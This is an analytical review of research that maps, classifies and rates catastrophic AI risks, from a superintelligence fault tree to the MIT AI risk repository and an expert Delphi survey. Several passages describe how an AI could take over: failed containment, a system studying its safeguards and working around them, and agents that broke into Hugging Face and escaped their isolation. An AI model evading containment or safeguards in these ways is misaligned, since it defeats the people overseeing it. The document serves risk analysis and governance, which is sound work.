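*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree to map the ways a superintelligence could seize control and cause a global catastrophe. The tree starts with the catastrophe at the top and works down through the events that could cause it. Events joined by an AND gate must all happen to cause the event above them, while any one of the events joined by an OR gate is enough.

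Their story begins with a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own hardware or software and so produce a series of ever more intelligent successors. They call this process takeoff. It ends in catastrophe only if all six of these conditions hold:

1. A superintelligence can arise in this way.
2. People build a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, and the resulting system gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world.
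4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Since an AND gate joins the six, preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. The same structure explains how informed people can reach very different estimates without being unreasonable about any single step. Another article in the review, by Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, compares the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom with those of Ben Goertzel. McLean and colleagues report that the two disagree about containment, human attempts to make the goals safe, and whether an AI would make its own goals safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pessimist puts each of these three failures at 90% and an optimist puts each at 10%, while they agree about everything else. Multiplying the three gives 72.9% for the pessimist and 0.1% for the optimist, so their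 estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of 729.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities themselves, because they considered the values too uncertain. The logic is also uncertain in places. Developers could build safeguards into a seed AI before launch, for instance by proving mathematically that its goals will stay the same as it improves. Or they could train it during takeoff, somewhat as parents bring up a child, if takeoff is slow enough for people to take part. Nobody knows whether one kind of safeguard is enough or both are necessary, so Barrett and Baum labelled the gate "AND/OR?". The answer greatly affects the risk. If each kind has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the overall chance of failure is 1% if either kind is enough and 19% if both are necessary.

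The containment branch has a similar problem. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either the limits on takeoff or the confinement of the finished superintelligence fails, but then say that both must fail. The second version fits their scenario better, because a superintelligence that stays confined has not gained its advantage.

The tree is more useful for finding where a measure would help, and Barrett and Baum attach five measures to it. Review boards could stop dangerous research projects before anyone builds a seed AI. Enhancing human abilities might let people keep up during a slow takeoff but would be useless in a fast one. Confining a superintelligence, or having other AIs police it, could keep it from dominating. Safety research could make its goals less dangerous, though not equally on every branch. Barrett and Baum divide failures to make the goals safe by three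 kinds of approach, five things that could go wrong, and whether they went wrong before or during takeoff, which gives 30 endpoints. Research that prevents a coding error at one endpoint may not prevent a mistaken theory at another.

Barrett and Baum also assume, without endorsing the assumption, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. Someone who rejects this would need only the conditions up to the failure of containment, and should consider catastrophe at least as likely, and probably more likely. The tree leaves out disasters that don't involve self-improving AI. A later, related paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), covers some of these. It traces six dangers step by step from hazard to harm, including cyberattacks, environmental damage and both sudden and gradual loss of control.

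Researchers have described more risk pathways, but the numbers are still missing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, concludes that analyses of catastrophic AI risk are still hard to use directly for choosing between safeguards or setting limits on acceptable risk.

### Risk standards and the United Nations

Both assessments in the review concluded that existing institutions were unfit for AGI. Bradley (2020) examined ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management. McLean and colleagues report that Bradley found critical shortcomings in the standard's methods for identifying risks and for assessing their likelihood and consequences.

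Bradley argued that nobody has data on what a superintelligence would do, and that people who try to imagine it tend to picture something that thinks like a person. Nuclear engineers can plan for accidents that have never happened by breaking a known kind of failure into parts and estimating how often each component fails, but the kind of failure a superintelligence would produce is unknown. The system might also study the safeguards and work around them, as a burglar does. Bradley therefore looked to methods for dealing with professional criminals and terrorists, which focus on the attacker's intent. Developers would monitor signs such as unexpected power use or processor load and step in before the system became strong enough to resist.

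Bradley's point about an adversary that adapts is good, and it applies to any checklist written as if the system were a passive machine. But Bradley did not study how AI companies manage risk, and infers that they use methods like ISO 31000 because nearly all technology projects do. The argument is also about superintelligence, so it does not show that the standard fails for weaker systems, which developers can test. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) tried instead to extend the ordinary approach, by writing guidance on catastrophic risks to accompany the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI framework.

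Nindler (2019) asked whether the United Nations could manage existential risks from AI. According to McLean and colleagues, Nindler concluded that the UN's legal and institutional powers need strengthening. Nindler proposed a treaty to regulate AI research and development, international oversight, an enforcement agency and, as a last resort, the use of force.

At the time, the UN was paying more attention to nuclear war than to AI. Boyd and Wilson searched the UN's digital library for mentions of existential risks, and 67 of the 97 they found were about nuclear war. Their study appears in CSER's *Recent publications July 2020* (2020), a digest from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. But in September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that he shared the concern that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to Reuters'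 *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026).

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* reports that international law already covers climate change and nuclear weapons, but usually inadequately, because the institutions often lack clear ways to enforce it. If AI followed the same pattern, Nindler's treaty would be easier to secure than the agency to enforce it.

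### What the reviewers complained about

McLean and colleagues also criticised the literature they reviewed. Most of the articles discuss a generic AGI, without saying what it can do, what goals it has or what job it performs. By their count, only three give a specific description, and Bradley's amounts to "malicious". This is a serious weakness, because most methods of risk assessment start from the task. An assessor could list the ways an AGI that prescribes medicines might harm patients, but has little to work with if told only that the machine is very intelligent.

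None of the articles discussed weapons or health care, although nine of the 45 AGI projects in an earlier survey by Seth Baum had military connections. The reviewers suggest that military research may be secret or may not focus on risk. They also found no agreed vocabulary, and recommend that panels of experts agree on one through repeated rounds of questions.

McLean and colleagues' main complaint is that so few peer-reviewed studies exist. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) lists 314 references, and McLean and colleagues counted fewer than a third of them as peer-reviewed journal articles. They worry that politicians and funding bodies, who often rely on such articles, may not take the danger seriously.

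### How well the review holds up

The review found little peer-reviewed work partly because its rules excluded conference papers. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that computer scientists publish much of their new research at conferences, many of which have their own peer review. Leaving those papers out exaggerates the gap. *AGI Safety Literature Review*, by Everitt et al., had surveyed a large number of safety problems and recent research on solving them, but the rules excluded it both as a conference paper and as a review. The rules also excluded Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, on which Barrett and Baum rely throughout.

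There is a case for the narrow rules, since McLean and colleagues wanted to know how far the discussion had turned into formal scientific study, and journal articles are a fair way to measure that. But the question they posed was what the risks are, and a reader who wants to know that needs the rest of the literature too.

The review's age is a bigger problem. Its search was done more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, when nobody could test a general-purpose system for most of these dangers. Researchers now can, at least in part. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 got around their isolation, a small but real instance of a category that was only hypothetical in the 16 articles. One branch of Barrett and Baum's tree describes a seed AI that is worse than people at most things but unusually good at programming and AI research. That also looks closer to current technology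 than it did.

The law has also changed. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both address loss of control. Whatever their effect, these rules came too late for Bradley or Nindler to consider, so the review's verdict of "inadequate management" applies to the period before them.

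### Controls instead of dangers

Sotala and Yampolskiy had organised much of the same field six years earlier, in some ways more usefully. They counted a risk as catastrophic if it might cause ten million or more deaths, and they sorted the proposed responses instead of the dangers. Societal responses include regulation. External constraints restrict what an AGI can do, for example by confining it. Internal constraints are part of its design, such as value learning, in which a system works out what people care about instead of following fixed instructions.

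McLean and colleagues fit their own findings into this scheme. They match races to develop AGI and poor management with societal controls, escape with external controls, and bad goals or ethics with internal controls. They assign no control to "existential risks", as one would expect, since that category names an outcome. The line between internal and external controls is also unclear. Sotala and Yampolskiy treat an Oracle AI as an internal design, whereas Barrett and Baum call it a form of confinement.

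Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe a danger that the six categories hardly cover, in which people gradually hand control to machines. Companies automate more and more work because it is cheaper, machines make an increasing share of the decisions, and eventually people cannot replace them even if they want to. McLean and colleagues' first category instead describes an AGI "removing itself" from human control. In the other of Sotala and Yampolskiy's two arguments, AGIs suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent, much as in Barrett and Baum's tree.

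For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the most promising responses were regulation, merging people with machines, confinement, Oracle AI and deliberately weakened motivations. For the long term, they preferred value learning and AGIs with human-like minds. Their review was a narrative one, without fixed rules for selecting sources, so another team might have chosen different literature. But it was much broader than the systematic review, and readers can see from its three groups who could do something about each danger.

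### An imagined combat aircraft

The reviewers had complained that AGI systems were vaguely described and that military research was missing, and they later addressed both problems. All six worked on *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022) and on a fuller study two years later. Both concern an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft system run by an AGI.

The team used two methods from the study of accidents. In one, analysts draw a map of a system's purposes, functions and equipment, then ask what would follow if each element failed. In the other, they map the links between tasks, people and machines and ask what would happen if each link broke. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, sorted the resulting risks into five categories:

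- **Sub-optimal performance**, when the system does its job badly.
- **Goal alignment**, when its goals conflict with what people want.
- **Superintelligence**, when it becomes too capable for people to manage.
- **Over-control**, meaning problems that come from too much control.
- **Enfeeblement**, when people come to depend on the system and lose abilities of their own.

Most of the performance risks, such as an aircraft missing its target, are familiar, and the team thinks existing military design procedures can handle them. Goal alignment and superintelligence, which the 2022 paper had already identified as the source of the most critical risks, are new to conventional safety management. For example, an aircraft that hits its target by sacrificing something else its commanders value may pass every performance test.

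These categories improve on the earlier six because they all describe ways a particular system could go wrong, rather than levels of severity, and because enfeeblement covers the gradual loss of control. Over-control is a useful addition because it implies that adding restrictions has drawbacks. The team calls for controls on developers, within the AGI and in the organisation around it, which is close to Sotala and Yampolskiy's scheme.

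However, the aircraft does not exist, so the analysts had to imagine both the AGI and its failures. The two sets of categories agree, but this is weak confirmation because the same people produced both. The study shows that specifying a system makes the list of risks more precise, but it can't show whether the list is complete or how likely each risk is.

### Later reviews

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), one of two later reviews, has much broader inclusion criteria, which allow conference papers, working papers, books, dissertations and reports. Its search terms include "artificial general intelligence", "existential risk" and "extinction", so it could pick up work that McLean and colleagues had to leave out. It is still limited to academic literature in English, and its focus on systemic risks makes it a poor substitute for a review of how a single AGI might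 fail.

*AI Risk*, a 2026 review, examines what authors mean when they call AI risky. Its rules exclude a text that lists ten prominent risks without discussing the concept of risk, so its selection criteria are almost the reverse of those used by McLean and colleagues. The review is more relevant to their complaint about vocabulary than to their six categories.

The two reviews cover a broader literature and examine its language, but neither repeats the 2020 search with newer articles. They therefore don't show whether philosophy still makes up half of the journal research on AGI risk now that there are capable systems to test.

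## What appears when all the classifications are compared?

McLean and colleagues reviewed only the literature on AGI, whereas *The AI risk repository* compares classifications of risks from AI of every kind. Peter Slattery of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and nine colleagues collected published frameworks, which they define as documents that propose their own structured list of AI risks, such as academic taxonomies or company reports. They copied out the risks in each framework and sorted them under common headings. The first version, released in August 2024, contained 777 risks from 43 frameworks. The latest, published in March 2026, contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

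Common headings help because authors use the same word for different dangers. "Privacy" can refer to a chatbot repeating medical records from its training data or a government using AI to watch its citizens. The repository puts the leak under privacy and the surveillance under malicious actors.

### Finding the frameworks

On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic research, and seven preprint collections. They looked for documents that contained a term for AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and a word such as "risk" or "harm". Together with citations and expert suggestions, the search produced 17,288 records.

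The reviewers labelled 264 randomly chosen records as relevant or irrelevant, then used software to put the records most likely to be relevant first. One condition for stopping was a run of 50 irrelevant records. They screened the titles and abstracts of 7,945 records and left the other 9,343 unread.

With this shortcut, the team nearly missed an important paper. They had picked four key papers as a check, and one was still several thousand places down the queue when the reviewers had met every other condition for stopping. They switched to a different model and found it almost immediately. However, this check could only catch missed papers that the team already knew about.

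The researchers read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Of these, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following citations, and 9 from experts. A keyword search alone would therefore have missed more than half.

All 31 frameworks added since then came from recommendations by experts, authors and the public. The team accepted 22 of the 44 documents suggested by March 2025, but only 9 of the 78 suggested during the rest of that year. The acceptance rate may have fallen because few broad frameworks were left to find, or because people began suggesting less suitable ones. Because the team did not run a new systematic search for the 2026 version, it could easily lack frameworks from outside the team's network.

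The rules exclude non-English documents, book chapters, theses, and frameworks about one industry or one category of risk. The team added the rule about single categories after registering its plan for the review. The rule makes sense for comparing general lists, but it hides subjects that specialists treat separately.

Of the 74 documents, 25 are peer-reviewed articles, 26 are preprints, 8 are conference papers and 15 are reports. All but five appeared after 2020. Only four are specifically about AGI, while 13 are about large language models and 27 don't define the kind of AI they cover. The repository therefore represents the literature on AI in general better than the literature on AGI.

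### From frameworks to entries

Five members of the team copied each category and subcategory into a spreadsheet with its description and page number, keeping the original wording. A category and its subcategories count as separate entries, and many frameworks describe the same dangers, so the 1,725 entries cover far fewer distinct risks.

Three members then classified the entries. They could sort 1,480 by cause and 1,506 by kind of harm. Most of the others lacked detail or did not describe a risk. For example, one entry read only "governance - regulation".

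The team needed two taxonomies because some frameworks describe causes and others describe harms. Critch and Russell's "diffusion of responsibility" is a cause that could lead to many kinds of harm, while a leak of private data could have many causes. The team built each taxonomy using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They chose the most suitable published scheme, tried to sort a sample of entries with it, revised it where entries did not fit, and repeated the process.

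The causal taxonomy began with Yampolskiy's grid. The coders found "cause" too broad, since it seemed to include intention and timing, so they asked about each separately:

- **Entity:** did a decision or action by a person or by an AI system cause the risk?
- **Intent:** was the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** does the risk occur before or after deployment, meaning use by customers or the public and not only by developers?

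Each question also allows the answer "other", for entries that are unclear or fit both options. The team first asked about an "actor" instead of an "entity", but an expert objected that this confused agents with tools, since a gun used to kill someone is not an actor.

The domain taxonomy began with six areas of risk from language models that DeepMind researchers led by Laura Weidinger listed in 2022. The entries that did not fit these areas were mostly about unsafe or unreliable systems, security flaws, races between developers and weak governance. The team added a seventh domain and several subdomains, and later separated an AI's harmful goals from its dangerous abilities. The 2024 version had 23 subdomains, and the 2026 version added a 24th for risks from AI systems interacting with one another.

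The table lists the seven domains, with figures from March 2026. The last column shows the percentage of frameworks that mention at least one risk in each domain.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks | Share of frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 14% | 70% |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security flaws and attacks on AI systems | 13% | 67% |
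| 3. Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality | 5% | 47% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and manipulation | 16% | 73% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human autonomy | 7% | 52% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human work; competition between developers; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
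| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | Goals that conflict with people's; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 26% | 78% |

### Classifying two invented risks

Suppose a framework lists the risk that a swindler could use AI to imitate a finance director's voice and persuade a clerk to transfer money. Under the causal taxonomy, coders would record a human entity, an intentional act and a time after deployment. They would place the risk in the malicious actors and misuse domain, under the fraud subdomain. This case is typical, since they recorded an intentional human act for 77% of the risks in that subdomain. Subdomains are best cited by name, because fraud is numbered 4.3 in the paper but 4.2 on the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

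One risk in the second framework is that a letting agency's AI, trained on old eviction records, could turn down reliable tenants from one ethnic group. This would be classified under unfair discrimination, with AI as the entity, no intent, and timing after deployment. If the framework had instead described the risk as developers training tenant-screening systems on biased records, the entity would be human and the timing before deployment, although the danger and the domain would be the same.

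The coders followed each framework's wording to avoid adding their own interpretations. The causal figures therefore show whom the frameworks present as responsible, not necessarily who could have prevented the harm. Coders attributed 71% of discrimination risks to AI systems and only 13% to people, yet *The AI risk repository* explains that people shape every part of the design, development and use of these systems. A regulator who took the 71% literally might demand a technical fix and overlook the company that chose the training data.

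### Who or what the frameworks blame

The two versions of the repository give these results:

| Measure | August 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI systems | 51% | 42% |
| Caused by people | 34% | 38% |
| Other or unclear entity | 15% | 20% |
| Intentional | 35% | 35% |
| Unintentional | 37% | 35% |
| Before deployment | 10% | 13% |
| After deployment | 65% | 62% |
| Average number of subdomains covered | 7 of 23 | 8 of 24 |
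| Range of subdomains covered | 2 to 16 | 1 to 20 |

Frameworks now attribute risks to people almost as often as to AI systems. In 2026, the most common combination of cause, intent and timing is a deliberate human act after deployment (18% of risks), followed by an unintended act by an AI system after deployment (14%). Only 5% of risks involve an AI system intentionally causing harm after deployment, although rogue AI is prominent in public debate.

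The fall in AI's share from 51% to 42% is harder to interpret. The newer frameworks probably name AI as the cause less often, but the coders also changed the definition of "Other", which now explicitly includes risks that arise from the interaction between people and AI. The team acknowledges that choosing between people and AI as the cause simplifies cases in which both contributed.

The team warns that the strong emphasis on deployed systems could distract attention from threats that arise during development, though it adds that the right balance depends on how common and severe the risks are. For example, most of the attack on Hugging Face came from an unreleased prototype, so it would count as pre-deployment in the repository. Coders placed only 3% of the risks in the cyberattack and weapons subdomain and 2% of multi-agent risks before deployment. An assessor who relied on the most common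 combinations would have looked for this kind of attack in deployed systems rather than unreleased ones.

The timing categories are also cruder than they look, because developers often release a model, monitor it, retrain it and release it again. The team accepts that "before" and "after" don't describe this cycle well.

### How much a framework covers

The average framework mentions only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none mentions all 24. However, the average framework includes about two-thirds of the seven domains, so it can appear broad while leaving much out. For example, a framework with a chapter on malicious use may discuss fraud at length but never mention weapons.

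*The AI risk repository* suggests that this partial coverage may cause gaps in risk management. This concern is fair for a general checklist, but less so for a framework with another purpose. Critch and Russell's tree covers only 4 subdomains, but it sorts harms by what the AI's creators expected, so it doesn't need to name each kind. Yampolskiy's grid also covers 4, and Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources of catastrophe cover 6.

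The review by McLean and colleagues also scores 4, for competition between developers, governance failure, conflicting goals and unreliability. "Poor ethics" fits under unreliability because that subdomain includes an inability to reason about moral questions. "Existential risks" has no subdomain of its own. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by kind of harm, not by size, so searching under one heading won't find every risk in the repository that could lead to human extinction.

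Five subdomains appear in more than half of the frameworks in the 2026 version:

- unfair discrimination, in 63%
- cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, in 60%
- loss of privacy, in 56%
- unreliability, in 56%
- disinformation and surveillance, in 51%.

The risk that AI systems have goals that conflict with people's goals comes just below, at 49%. AI welfare and rights appear least often, in 3% of frameworks (two documents). Multi-agent risks appear in 7%. Loss of a shared reality and unequal performance across groups each appear in 16%.

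Some of these low figures result from the selection rules. The team cites the report *Taking AI welfare seriously* but does not include it among the 74 frameworks. A rule against documents that cover a single category of risk would exclude such a report. The team does not seem to have applied this rule strictly, because two of the included frameworks each fall within a single subdomain, one of them on multi-agent risks. The figures are good evidence that general lists rarely mention AI welfare, but weak evidence of how much research exists on it.

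The coverage figures are most useful to someone about to write a risk assessment. The team recommends using the 24 subdomains as a checklist when reviewing a product before release. A company preparing a tutoring chatbot would probably think of false answers and toxic content on its own. The list would also prompt it to ask whether pupils might become dependent on the chatbot or whether it works less well in some languages. This use depends only on whether the list includes a risk, not on how many frameworks mention it.

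A checklist in a spreadsheet is harder to use in automated compliance systems. In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) point out that the repository's taxonomy is not available in machine-readable form. They developed a vocabulary that lets software link risks to particular uses of AI and search the results.

### Mentions and danger

The percentages measure how often frameworks mention a risk, and the result depends on whether one counts entries or frameworks. Toxic content makes up 8% of the entries but appears in 33% of frameworks, while cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 5% of the entries but appear in 60% of frameworks. By these figures, a framework that covers toxic content has about five entries on it on average, compared with fewer than two for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. A framework that lists hate speech, profanity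 and pornography separately adds three entries, while one that warns of engineered pandemics may add only one.

Counting frameworks instead of entries removes this effect, but it still doesn't measure danger. A risk may appear in many lists because it is already common and easy to document, or because it is rare but horrifying. It may also be missing because it is new. The team agrees that the repository does not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they affect one another, and calls for research that does. Experts could, for example, rate each subdomain. The counts also can't show whether authors overlook particular harms such as deskilling and addiction, because a short entry under "overreliance" might cover both or neither.

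If only a few general frameworks include a risk, organisations that rely on a single general framework will probably not find it there. This is a practical problem even if the risk turns out to be small.

### Borrowed categories

Like the 16 articles on AGI, the 74 frameworks are not independent of one another. Four groups wrote nine of them. Weidinger's group wrote three, and the groups led by Bernd Wirtz, Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio wrote two each. The coders noted that Weidinger's papers list near-identical risks, and other authors have probably borrowed from her papers too. By November 2025, Google Scholar listed 1,106 citations of the earliest Weidinger paper, more than for any other framework in the repository.

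Suppose one influential paper lists discrimination, and nine later papers copy the category without further investigation. The repository would show ten mentions, although only one group had looked for the problem. The team excludes documents that only repeat an existing framework, which removes the most obvious copies, but it does not weight the rest by how independent they are. Tracing citations, or counting each research group once, would show how much this affects the counts.

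The choice of starting scheme creates another bias. The domain taxonomy grew out of Weidinger's list, so frameworks that resemble that list are likely to score well on coverage. Weidinger's own three papers cover 13, 13 and 15 subdomains, compared with an average of 8. The team acknowledges that any starting scheme shapes how the risks are viewed, and says it tried to limit the effect by following each author's exact wording. This protects the meaning of individual entries, but the original headings still influence how finely the taxonomy divides each subject. For instance, competition between developers is one subdomain, while harm from false, toxic or discriminatory content is spread over several.

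The repository could also increase the borrowing. The team hopes that people writing new frameworks will use it to fill gaps, for example by adding AI welfare. If they do, later versions of the repository will show more attention to AI welfare, partly because the repository recommended it.

### One domain for each risk

The domains overlap by design, but the coders assigned each entry only to the subdomain that seemed most relevant. As a result, the domain totals can make researchers seem less interested in some subjects than they are. Misinformation, for example, has the lowest share of any domain, at 5%, but it mainly covers false information that spreads without anyone intending to deceive. The coders usually put deliberate disinformation under malicious actors, in a subdomain that holds another 6% of the entries.

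The attack on Hugging Face could go under cyberattacks, multi-agent risks or conflicting goals, and choosing one would leave it out of the counts for the other two. A second column would record the additional subdomains, while the totals would still use a single main label.

The classifications also depend on who assigns them. One person coded each entry, consulting the team about some of them, and the team concedes that having two people extract and code the entries independently would reduce errors and bias. Two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 test records during the search for frameworks, but this is weak evidence that the coding is reliable, because deciding whether a paper is relevant is much easier than choosing among 24 subdomains. The team has not yet tested whether outsiders would classify new risks in the same way.

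Such a test is becoming more important as others adopt the categories. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, already uses software to classify its cases under an earlier version with 23 subdomains. Comparing these cases with the published frameworks could show whether the harms the frameworks list are the ones that occur. The comparison will only be reliable if different people, and the software, apply each category in the same way.

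## Which risks do experts judge most serious?

The AI risk repository counts mentions of each risk but does not measure its danger, so in late 2025 some of its creators asked specialists to judge how likely and how severe the harms would be. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts from 37 countries rated the repository's 24 subdomains. For 18 of these, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10%. Other panels have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 1% or far less. Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different definitions of a catastrophe.

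### How the experts gave their ratings

In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions in several rounds without meeting. After each round, the organisers show everyone the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and members can then revise their own answers. Members don't have to contradict a famous colleague in public, and they can discover when they disagreed only because they read a question differently.

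Saeri and colleagues held the first round in September 2025. In October and November, participants saw charts of the earlier ratings, other experts' comments and AI-written summaries of those comments, and could revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. To qualify, experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of specialists per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

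The severity scale has five levels. It covers ten kinds of harm, two of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
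| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The other eight include damage to infrastructure, privacy and democracy. A global collapse of democracy would therefore count as catastrophic even if nobody died.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels. An expert who gave 20 points to "substantial", 60 to "severe" and 20 to "catastrophic" would be estimating a 20% chance of catastrophe and a mean severity of 4. The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

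### The highest-rated risks

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual. The last two columns show the average estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets where Saeri and colleagues give one.

| Risk | Mean severity | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
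| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads to unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The means are so close that we can infer very little from the order of the five. The confidence intervals show roughly how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how close it is to the truth.

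Mean severity is also a poor guide to the worst outcomes, because it treats every step on the scale as equal. A risk that is certain to do severe harm has a mean of 4, and so does a risk with even chances of substantial and catastrophic harm, although the second could kill far more people. False information can therefore have a mean severity close to that of dangerous capabilities despite a much lower chance of catastrophe. The percentages are more useful to a reader who cares mainly about mass deaths.

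With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). One expert thought power centralisation would persist because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

The figure for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%. One participant suggested that developers could slow the race by founding a jointly owned insurance company, through which they would police one another. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations brief, so different experts may have imagined very different policies, and the falls are weak evidence about what any particular policy would achieve.

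### What worries the experts most

Saeri and colleagues also asked every participant which three of the 24 risks most concerned them over the next five years. Participants most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality (21.6% each). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, so even the top risk received only about twice that. The loss of a shared reality was among the five most chosen risks, although few of the repository's frameworks mention it.

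Three of these five are also in the top five for severity. The other two risks rated most severe, competitive dynamics and false information, are not among the leading concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th as a concern but only 20th for severity. One reason for such differences may be that every expert could choose any risk as a concern, whereas only self-declared specialists in a risk rated its severity. The severity scale also has no column for a slow loss of human judgment that would be very hard to reverse, which is what one expert who chose overreliance feared. It has none for harm to AI systems either, so Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding from the low rating for AI welfare that the subject is unimportant.

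### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The experts judged the most vulnerable groups to be people who use AI and people affected by AI that others use, such as job applicants screened by an employer's software. They typically rated both groups highly or extremely vulnerable. They considered companies that supply computing power and data to be the least vulnerable. Among 14 sectors of the economy, they rated information, finance and national security the most exposed.

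The experts assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One participant disagreed, comparing blaming developers for discrimination with blaming knife makers for knife crime, and thought users should carry more of the responsibility. Another, writing about fraud, said that holding regulators responsible for AI risks was like holding judges responsible for crimes, since a regulator's job is to make someone else deal with the problem. More data could help settle who is vulnerable, but it would not settle these arguments, because they are about who ought to act.

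The people vulnerable to a risk are often not the ones responsible for managing it. Airline passengers can't inspect the engines, so they rely on manufacturers and regulators to prevent crashes. But aviation has mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability, and Saeri and colleagues consider the equivalents for AI new or absent.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The study's financial threshold is much easier to reach than its threshold for deaths. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* treats 12,000 expected deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. At that rate, a million deaths would equal more than $8 trillion, over 80 times the financial threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* includes a question about disease outbreaks that pairs 100,000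 deaths with $1 trillion, which implies a similar figure of $10 million per death.

The experts' comments suggest that the lower financial threshold affected their answers. One pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. Others treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, apparently because they had spread the $100 billion over five years. By that measure, ordinary crime is close to catastrophic. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Five such years would exceed $100 billion, although AI would be responsible for only part of that.

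Participants also differed over whether to include knock-on effects in their ratings. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe systems. Another gave lack of transparency a low chance because its consequences belonged under other headings. Both approaches are reasonable, but mixing them makes the ratings hard to compare.

Some headings also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate attacks by people using AI, while "dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI that helped a terrorist make a bioweapon could belong under both. The two highest percentages in the study may therefore partly refer to the same disasters.

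For this reason among others, the 24 probabilities can't be added together. Eighteen risks at 10% each would add up to 180%, which is impossible for a probability. The chance of at least one catastrophe among those 18 would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always happened together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for an overall figure, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated.

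The percentages average the opinions of people who chose to specialise in these dangers, perhaps often because they were already worried. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts who volunteered may be more concerned than other experts, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The method of averaging also affects the estimate. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, asked its members how likely AI was to cause more than a million deaths in any single year of the next ten. Six of them answered 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The ordinary average, which Saeri and colleagues use, would be 17%. Samotsvety used a geometric mean of the odds, which is less sensitive to a few high answers, and got about 10%.

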